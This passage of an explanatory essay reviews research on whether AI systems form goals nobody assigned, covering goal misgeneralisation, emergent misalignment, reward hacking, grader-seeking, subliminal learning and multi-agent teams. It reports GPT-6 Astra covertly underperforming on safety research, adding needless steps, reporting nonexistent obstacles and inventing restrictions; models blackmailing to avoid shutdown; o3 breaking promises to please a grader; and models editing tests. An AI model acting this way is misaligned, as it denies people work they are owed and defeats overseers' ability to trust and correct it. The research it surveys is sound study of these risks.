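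Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) partly answers the critics by having 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models preferred technical jobs to real estate, explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and well-written prompts to badly written ones. They also had a preference for leisure. As in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues could not explain many of these preferences by training objectives. This is better evidence that the preferences guide behaviour, at least in choosing tasks. It doesn't show that a model would make an extra effort to get the tasks it likes.

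Mistakes complicate all these tests. Suppose a model chooses one of two options 90% of the time. It may have a moderate preference for that option, or it may have an overwhelming preference but answer at random a fifth of the time, since half of the random answers would still favor that option. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by making the preferred option more attractive. The model with the moderate preference should then choose it nearly 100% of the time, while the model that sometimes answers at random stays at 90%. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and random lapses together from 15 kinds of choice, which makes it less likely that a lapse will be mistaken for a preference.

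### Looking inside and reading the reasoning

A model's internal activations might show whether it has a goal when its behaviour can't. Researchers usually study them with a probe, a small program trained to predict something about a model from its activations. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could predict a model's utilities, and did so better in larger models. Arghal and colleagues used probes to distinguish an agent that lacks a goal from one that makes mistakes in pursuing it. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a target square on a grid. The probe recovered a blurred map of the grid from the model's activations, and on average 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on that map. Many of the agent's failures therefore look like errors about where things were. Some of those moves were probably right on the map by chance, since more than one of the four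 possible moves often leads towards the target.

The same agent also seemed to pursue a second goal. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

A probe may find information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues could read the map from a single layer of the network, but they had to change the activations in all the layers at once to change the agent's moves. Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success, since copying their model's encoded next step into another program usually triggered the same operation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe predicted which tasks two models would choose, and that pushing their activations in the direction it had found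 strongly affected which task they completed. But when a model was playing an evil character, the same push made it more evil. The probe seems to have found how well something suits the character the model is playing, which may not be what the model prefers in any other role.

Developers can also read what a model writes as it works, but models don't always do what they write. In Everitt and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Menon and colleagues' agents often wrote that they were following the assigned goal while their investments drifted. Arike and colleagues scored trades because they thought a model's account of its own goal might be unfaithful. When they did ask models about their goals, the answers matched the trades quite well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini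 named the wrong goal in most runs. But the answers could match because a model can read the record of its trades and describe the goal they seem to serve.

### Signs of a goal

No single test can establish a goal, but some results make one more likely than the alternatives:

- The system stops an act once it learns that the act no longer helps, and tries something different to get the same result. A system acting from habit would carry on.
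- It pursues the same outcome when the character it is playing, its audience and the kind of text it is writing all change. In a played role, the pursuit would end with the role.
- It keeps pursuing the outcome after someone has corrected its false beliefs and clarified its instructions. If the behaviour was an error, it should disappear.
- It gives up something else it would otherwise choose, such as a higher score or an easier task, to bring the outcome about. Random lapses would not favour the same outcome each time.

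## Training experiments in which unassigned goals appeared

Tests on a finished system can suggest that it has a goal, but they rarely show where the goal came from. Researchers who control the training can learn more by training two systems that differ in one respect and comparing what each pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with the video game CoinRun, in which an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin.

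### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. Throughout training, the coin lay against a wall at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation.

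Even an agent that ignored coins would run into some by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that training made the agent better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin's fixed position was almost certainly the cause. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent got much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to train an agent to find them anywhere. The reward was the same in all these cases, and only the coin's position in training differed.

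The agent's learned goal is harder to identify. It might have been heading for the wall, since the coin had always been beside one. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. The agent may also have had no goal, only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares how likely the behaviour would be from an agent pursuing some reward and from a mere device. They could calculate the result only for a small grid, because the computation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

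In another game, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying. The agent may never have had opening chests as a goal, although it looks as if it kept pursuing keys after they stopped serving that goal. Keys appeared more often than rewards and usually led to them, which may have made pursuing keys easier to learn.

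### From insecure code to robbing banks

The CoinRun agent went wrong at the game it had trained on, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow task could also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned, or further trained, finished chat models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

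Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither showed broad misalignment on the standard test questions, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the user's reasons mattered because they gave an innocent explanation for the assistant's behaviour. Without such an explanation, someone who hides flaws in a stranger's program probably means harm.

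The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows that this can't be the full explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, one with safety training and one without, on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Both versions became misaligned to a similar degree, though the second had no safety training to lose. After learning from bad advice about cars, the safety-trained version answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Good advice on the same subjects did not make either version misaligned.

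To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for patterns that had become more active after training on the bad advice, and found one they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The pattern therefore helps cause the misalignment.

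GPT-4o probably didn't learn this character from scratch. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in another model, o3-mini, by using reinforcement learning to reward inaccurate answers. A reward gives a model far less information about how to behave than a written example does, so they concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to produce by training, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. If such characters come from training text, changing that text should change them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding text about misaligned AI to a model's first stage of training raised the rate at which it chose misaligned actions, on questions related to that text, from 45% to 51%. The effect is modest, but it shows that what people write about machines can influence how machines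 behave.

A model can have a bad character without having a goal. A model that recommends bank robbery to one user and praises Nazis to another doesn't seem to be working towards anything in particular. Most of these tests also score only one answer to one question, so they can't show whether the model would try another way if its first attempt failed.

The character a model shows also depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues made a misaligned model behave well again with a few hundred harmless examples, but Dubiński and colleagues found that such fixes can hide the misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation, and it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25%. They also retested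 models trained on examples in which users requested insecure code for legitimate purposes. Including these purposes in training had prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but in GPT-4.1 it had also made such purposes a cue for misalignment. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, although GPT-4o hardly did so at all.

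Real training data is also a mixture, so an ordinary model could have a similar problem that standard tests miss. These experiments don't show how common such problems are. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write their bad advice so they could study its effects. When they fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

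### Permission to cheat

Companies may accidentally teach their models to cheat. A model cheats, or "reward hacks", when it earns a reward without doing the task properly, for example by editing the tests that are supposed to check its code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning similar to the company's own went on to misbehave in other ways. Further training on human feedback left it misaligned in some contexts but not others.

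Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect at OpenAI. Cheating on real coding tasks made their models more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. In these studies, cheating affected more than the task on which a model learned it, though the size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. This technique, called inoculation prompting, substantially reduced the broader misalignment, even though the training still rewarded the same cheating. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so learning to cheat in this setting needn't make it more willing to break rules in general.

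*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains this by how much training has to change the model's behavior. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of tasks when nobody mentions cheating and on 60% when the prompt allows it, and that training raises either rate to 95%. Without permission, training has to add 90 percentage points, and making the model generally less scrupulous may be an easy way to do that. With permission, training has to add only 35 points, which it can do by making the model use the permission more often. Once the prompt no longer allows cheating, the model should have much less reason to cheat.

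If this is right, prompts that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training should work better, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a study that found this. *Inoculation Prompting* also found that only prompts relevant to the behaviour work. But its experiments used written examples, and reinforcement learning may work differently.

Dubiński and colleagues found that this remedy, too, can leave some misalignment in place. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. Without a system prompt, the model behaved much better than one trained without that description, but it gave misaligned answers when a new prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1.

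They then tested whether it helps to train a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to. After it trained on its own wrong answers, repeating that prompt made 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's wrong answers. Training on its own answers also meant that similar but harmless prompts no longer had any effect. This is encouraging for companies that use inoculation in reinforcement learning, but another model, Qwen3-32B, didn't benefit from training on its own answers.

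### Learning what the grader wants

A model that cheats may have learned a few tricks, or it may have become a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker can look just like a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend. To test whether a model was a reward-seeker, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what it believed about its grader.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, graders preferred code that builds lists in a single line and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader likes, its beliefs about the grader must be influencing it. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may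 suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

The documents had to describe two parties who disagreed. In an early attempt, the documents described only one party, stating that EU law favoured single-line lists. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership inferred from them that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote single-line lists.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed much less over the run. If the later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents, the gaps between those parties should have widened too, unless the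 model had hardly any preference between them.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which then turned out to be necessary for its task. The figures show how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
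|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues prefer to compare odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further. For the late version, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.87 ÷ 0.13 = 6.7 under one belief and 0.09 ÷ 0.91 = 0.1 under the other, a ratio of nearly 70. For the early version, the ratio was about 2. In one attempt, the late version recalled that the leadership would count a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran tests and that the tests would fail if it kept the promise, so it should make the promise and break it.

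The late version had broken its promises at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks therefore changed its behavior little, and the large effect came from reading that the grader rewarded honesty. Perhaps the model had already assumed that it would be graded on finishing the task.

These results come from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend was also weaker on two of the four main coding tests. Because no parallel run used different rewards, the o3 results alone can't show which part of the training made the model side with the grader. An experiment with two open models comes closer to isolating the cause. Redwood Research had trained copies of them with rewards for passing tests, and the copies had learned to edit the test files. On a set of short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's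 preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the copy trained by Redwood. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the copies seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

The method can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it, because the model would respond to the documents in the same way in either case.

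### Doing less without saying so

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers encountered an unassigned goal, or something like one, during their ordinary work. When they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project to evaluate sabotage by AI models, then progressed rapidly after switching to another model. OpenAI published its investigation, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes the investigation's tests in detail.

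The investigators made pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research into making AI more capable. They scored Astra's work against a hidden checklist. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety versions and about 16% in the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about the same on both, so the safety versions probably weren't harder to understand.

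Open refusals account for little of this six-point gap, which was still 5 points without them. It was 4.7 points after the investigators also removed attempts in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when they removed every attempt in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt. The doubts may have caused the poor work. But tasks that looked more dangerous may have led to both the doubts and the poor work, in which case removing the attempts with doubts would also have removed the poor work, even if the doubts had not caused it.

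OpenAI considered excessive caution the simplest explanation for Astra's behavior. Some people feared that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research, but OpenAI found no sign in Astra's reasoning of a plan to do so or of an attempt to hide its abilities. Much safety research, such as teaching models to evade monitors, looks harmful out of context. Telling Astra to be careful also widened the gap by half, as one would expect if caution were the cause. Still, OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. Caution also doesn't excuse the secrecy. The researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that an aligned model would have openly declined to help.

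Under this explanation, the goal was partly assigned. Developers train models not to assist with harm, and Astra may have applied that lesson too broadly. But nobody asked it to hide what it was doing. In one case, it left a grader's reasoning out of the data a researcher had asked for, and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

The gap was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew during training. OpenAI found that in some tests one of the graders scored secretly withholding help higher than either refusing openly or completing the task. Under the Price equation, such a grader could make the behaviour spread, but OpenAI couldn't establish that it had.

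The investigators also suspected a set of fine-tuning examples, because training on them made a model more likely to invent restrictions on what it had permission to do. When they subtracted the weight changes produced by this training from the finished Astra, the gap disappeared. But subtracting weights isn't the same as training a model without those examples, and further experiments didn't show that the examples could explain the behaviour by themselves.

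Betley and colleagues could be fairly confident about the cause because they chose what to vary and compared models that differed only in what the users had asked for. OpenAI started with the behaviour and had to search a long and complicated training process for its source. To make an equally good comparison, OpenAI would have to retrain Astra once without the suspect grader, once without the suspect examples, and perhaps once without both, in case they mattered only in combination. The small experiments therefore make it plausible that ordinary training could give a product an unassigned goal, but they can't show which part of the training did so in any given product.

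### Systems built to choose their own goals

In the experiments described so far, developers either tried to assign a goal and got something else, or taught bad behaviour to see what would follow. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others have instead built agents meant to choose their own goals, which they call autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) contrasts agents that follow instructions with autotelic agents, which set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them.

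*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure. The agent observes its situation, picks a goal from a range of possible ones and tries to reach it. It can also learn from its failures by relabelling them. If it tried to put a block on a shelf but dropped it in a box, it can treat this as a successful attempt to put a block in a box. The agent then scores its attempts with its own internal reward and uses the scores to improve. It also updates how it represents and picks goals, so that it can move on to harder ones as it masters the easy ones.

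Whether these goals are the designer's depends on how much she decided in advance. If she writes a list of 100 goals and the agent picks one at random, she supplied every goal and nothing about the agent affects which one it pursues. The goal is more the agent's own when its choice depends on what it has learned, and even more so when it can add to the list. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) recommends expressing goals in language because an agent can then combine the goals it knows into new ones. An agent that can open a box and lift a lamp could decide to lift the box. With 20 verbs and 50 objects there are 1,000 combinations, and the designer may never have thought of most of them.

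Samuel would reply, correctly, that the designer still put in the rule for making goals. But a teacher who tells her pupils to choose their own essay topics also makes the rule, and we normally say the topic is the pupil's, even though the teacher required the essay. An autotelic agent's goals seem to be its own in about this sense. It picks a goal at the start of each attempt and can pick a different one for the next, but the designer's assignment to keep choosing goals and learning to reach them doesn't change. There would be a stronger case that the agent had a final goal nobody assigned if it kept going back to the box after its own procedure had moved on to other goals.

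Unlike an autotelic agent, the CoinRun agent had no built-in way of choosing goals, but it consistently pursued one its designers hadn't intended. They would reject that goal, whereas the designer of an autotelic agent may be delighted by a goal she never thought of.

An autotelic agent's choice of goal can also affect another agent's goal. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), two autotelic agents share an environment and can exchange messages to coordinate their goals. One agent, chosen at random as leader, picks its own goal first. If the follower chooses its goal to fit the leader's message, the immediate source of that goal is another machine.

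## Experiments on passing goals to a machine and between machines

A goal has passed from one agent to another only if the second agent goes on working for the outcome unprompted, and tries other means if its first attempt fails. An agent that does what another wants may only be following an order, which the sender can cancel, or repeating a habit it has copied. Most experiments on passing goals use a less demanding test, so an order or a habit would often explain their results just as well.

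### Giving a machine a goal instead of rules

People usually give machines goals through instructions, which can be more or less explicit. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what people ask for when they can leave out the details. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it.

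| Who reports | What the participant decides | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | What to report after each roll | about 95% |
| A machine following rules | Which number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Which of three sets of past reports to train it on | about 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

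In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think the vaguer methods make people feel less guilty about cheating. Someone who writes a rule to report a six whenever the die shows a two can hardly avoid seeing that he is asking for a lie, but he can turn a dial towards profit without thinking about any particular lie. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the results, at least for the example sets, because a separate group of people generally predicted correctly what a machine would learn from each one. The percentages are hard to compare directly because a dial setting is less clearly a lie than a false report, but the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead.

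This makes it harder to say which goals are unassigned. Judging by the instruction alone, a participant who turned the dial to profit assigned only profit, and the lying came from the machine. But far fewer people asked for lies when they had to spell them out, which suggests that some used the dial to get lies they didn't want to ask for. An instruction may leave out an instrumental goal because nobody thought of it or because somebody preferred not to write it down.

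In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language telling a human agent and a machine how to report die rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more of it from machines than from humans. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Ending the instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls reduced the models' cheating more than a general reminder about fairness did. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are old by now.

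The same models reported honestly when people asked them to, so they were probably following instructions and had not formed a goal of their own to make a profit. The human agents behaved more like Luck and d'Inverno's autonomous agents, which can refuse a goal, while the models behaved more like the cup in Luck and d'Inverno's example, which serves the purpose of whoever uses it.

### Training a company's values into a model

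An instruction affects a model only while it is in the prompt, but developers want some goals to last. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave and why. It also tests them on fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude 4 models sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of them.

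Researchers first tried the obvious method, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that faces a dilemma like those in the tests and doesn't take the unethical option. This cut misbehaviour from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail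 from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

A model that had only learned to refuse one kind of temptation would not have improved in situations so unlike its training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems closer to that kind of model. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never blackmails anyone there, but it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

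There is also some evidence that the values belong to a character the model plays. In one test, the original Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that under another name, the model falls back on what it learned about AIs from ordinary text, including science fiction. A value that depends on the name in the prompt is less secure than one the model would keep in any role.

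Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote more pessimistically in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that worked best, and their first attempt failed in much the way Lindsey describes. Their tests also mainly measure whether a model avoids doing harm. A model can refuse to blackmail an engineer without having her welfare as a goal, and a test for that goal would have to check whether the model takes any trouble to protect her.

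Training can also pass on behavior that the developer never wanted. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that the update also urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that the problems became apparent only when users reported them. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the influence of the reward that had limited flattery.

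Each user who clicked thumbs-up was approving a particular answer, not asking for a flatterer, and training combined their approvals. Suppose users approve of 72% of flattering answers and 70% of plain ones. Few people would notice the difference, but over many rounds of training it would make flattery more common, as the Price equation predicts.

The reports don't show whether GPT-4o had approval as a goal or only a habit of praising people. A user who hated compliments could have provided a test, because a model with only the habit would have kept complimenting him, while one with approval as a goal would have become blunt. A model with the goal would be harder to catch, since the people most likely to complain about flattery would see the least of it.

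### A preference hidden in numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it can give a small model some of a larger one's abilities. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up a teacher's preference from data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in 2026.

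*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experimenters tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else. They train the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists, and ask it what its favourite animal is. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of the experiment, in which cats made up 42% of the animals students said they loved, compared with 8% for the original model.

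Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights, and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how much each weight affects the outputs that the student will train on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this change by the teacher's shows whether the two point the same way:

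Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves at least partly toward the teacher whenever the training outputs show any difference between them.

For example, imagine a model with only two weights. The number it writes is the sum of the two, and its liking for cats depends only on the second. Training the teacher to like cats raises its second weight by 1, so its numbers also go up by 1. The student is trained only on these higher numbers. Raising either weight would bring its own numbers closer to them, so training raises both a little, perhaps by 0.1 each. The student now likes cats slightly more, although its training data contained only numbers. In a different model, the weights that affect numbers might not affect its liking for cats, which is why a shared starting point helps.

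*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first step, and that nothing guarantees later steps will point the same way once the teacher has moved far from the start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with images of handwritten digits. The student's steps kept pointing weakly towards the teacher's trait throughout training, and this helped cause the student to acquire it.

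The cat-loving teacher also differs from the one in the theorem because its weights are unchanged and it only has an extra instruction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed push added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar push. When they cancelled the push in the teacher while it was writing numbers, its students hardly acquired the preference. Students did acquire it from a teacher given the push without the instruction. The push also helps explain why some preferences don't pass to students. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, it didn't change the original model's answers, and the students didn't learn to prefer those animals.

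Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. They found it when they trained a limited number of added weights, the usual way to fine-tune with less computing power, but not when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student that had learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves named wolves about 50% of the time when the test began with the same standard sentence as its training, which gave the model's name and maker. Without that sentence, it named wolves 13% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. Because the preference nearly disappeared without the standard sentence, it looks more like a conditioned response than a goal.

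In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect in a small model when they trained all of its weights. They also found it between models that had different starting weights, training data and designs. This counts against the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that a student must share the teacher's starting weights to recover the preference from its outputs. The effect is still much stronger when they share them. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in the comparison group did, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

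Tang and colleagues also tested how the numbers carry the preference, by replacing the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. These lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in one family of small models, and between 5% and 36% in another. In earlier work on larger models, shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed the effect. The preference may therefore lie in how often each number appears or in the order of the numbers, depending on the model.

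"Preference" may be too strong a word for what the students learn. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students answered cats 39% of the time, almost as often as the students of the cat lover. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students almost never named cats. In this case, the students mainly picked up the topic of cats. The teacher's attitude sometimes matters more. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. Even then, the student may not learn exactly what the teacher likes, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the effect spreads among similar colours.

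These experiments mostly measure what a student names or depicts, and a student can name cats often without acting to help them. Zhou and Ackerman's models likewise worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked high. To test whether a goal had passed to the student, experimenters could let it choose between an easy task and a tedious one that would help a cat shelter. If a cat lover's student chose the tedious task more often than other students did, and a cat hater's student did not, the cat lover's student would have acquired something much more like a goal.

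### Conventions and teams

Models can also influence one another without any training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language models play a naming game in which pairs of agents each picked a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and each agent could remember only its own recent rounds. Eventually most of the group settled on one name, although nobody had chosen it for them. A large enough minority that always used a different name could then bring the others over to it.

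The prompt had given every agent the goal of matching its partner, and this goal stayed the same throughout. An agent that changed names when its partners did changed only its means of reaching that goal, like a traveller who drives on the left in Britain. The experiment shows that a few agents can change a group's behaviour without changing any member's goal.

Agents may also act alike without influencing one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could each handle a limited number of requests. In some groups all nine agents received the same random number, and in others each received a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently. Groups whose members had different numbers used the services more fully, because the agents were less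 likely to make the same choice. So when agents agree, an observer has to rule out a shared input before concluding that one of them persuaded the rest.

Teams of agents can also lose a goal that their user assigned. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and to cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, and the average cost could not be lower than

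(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by one agent. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at three points. A model's safety when it works alone is evidently a poor guide to its safety in a team.

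Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model. Another weakness is that the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations.

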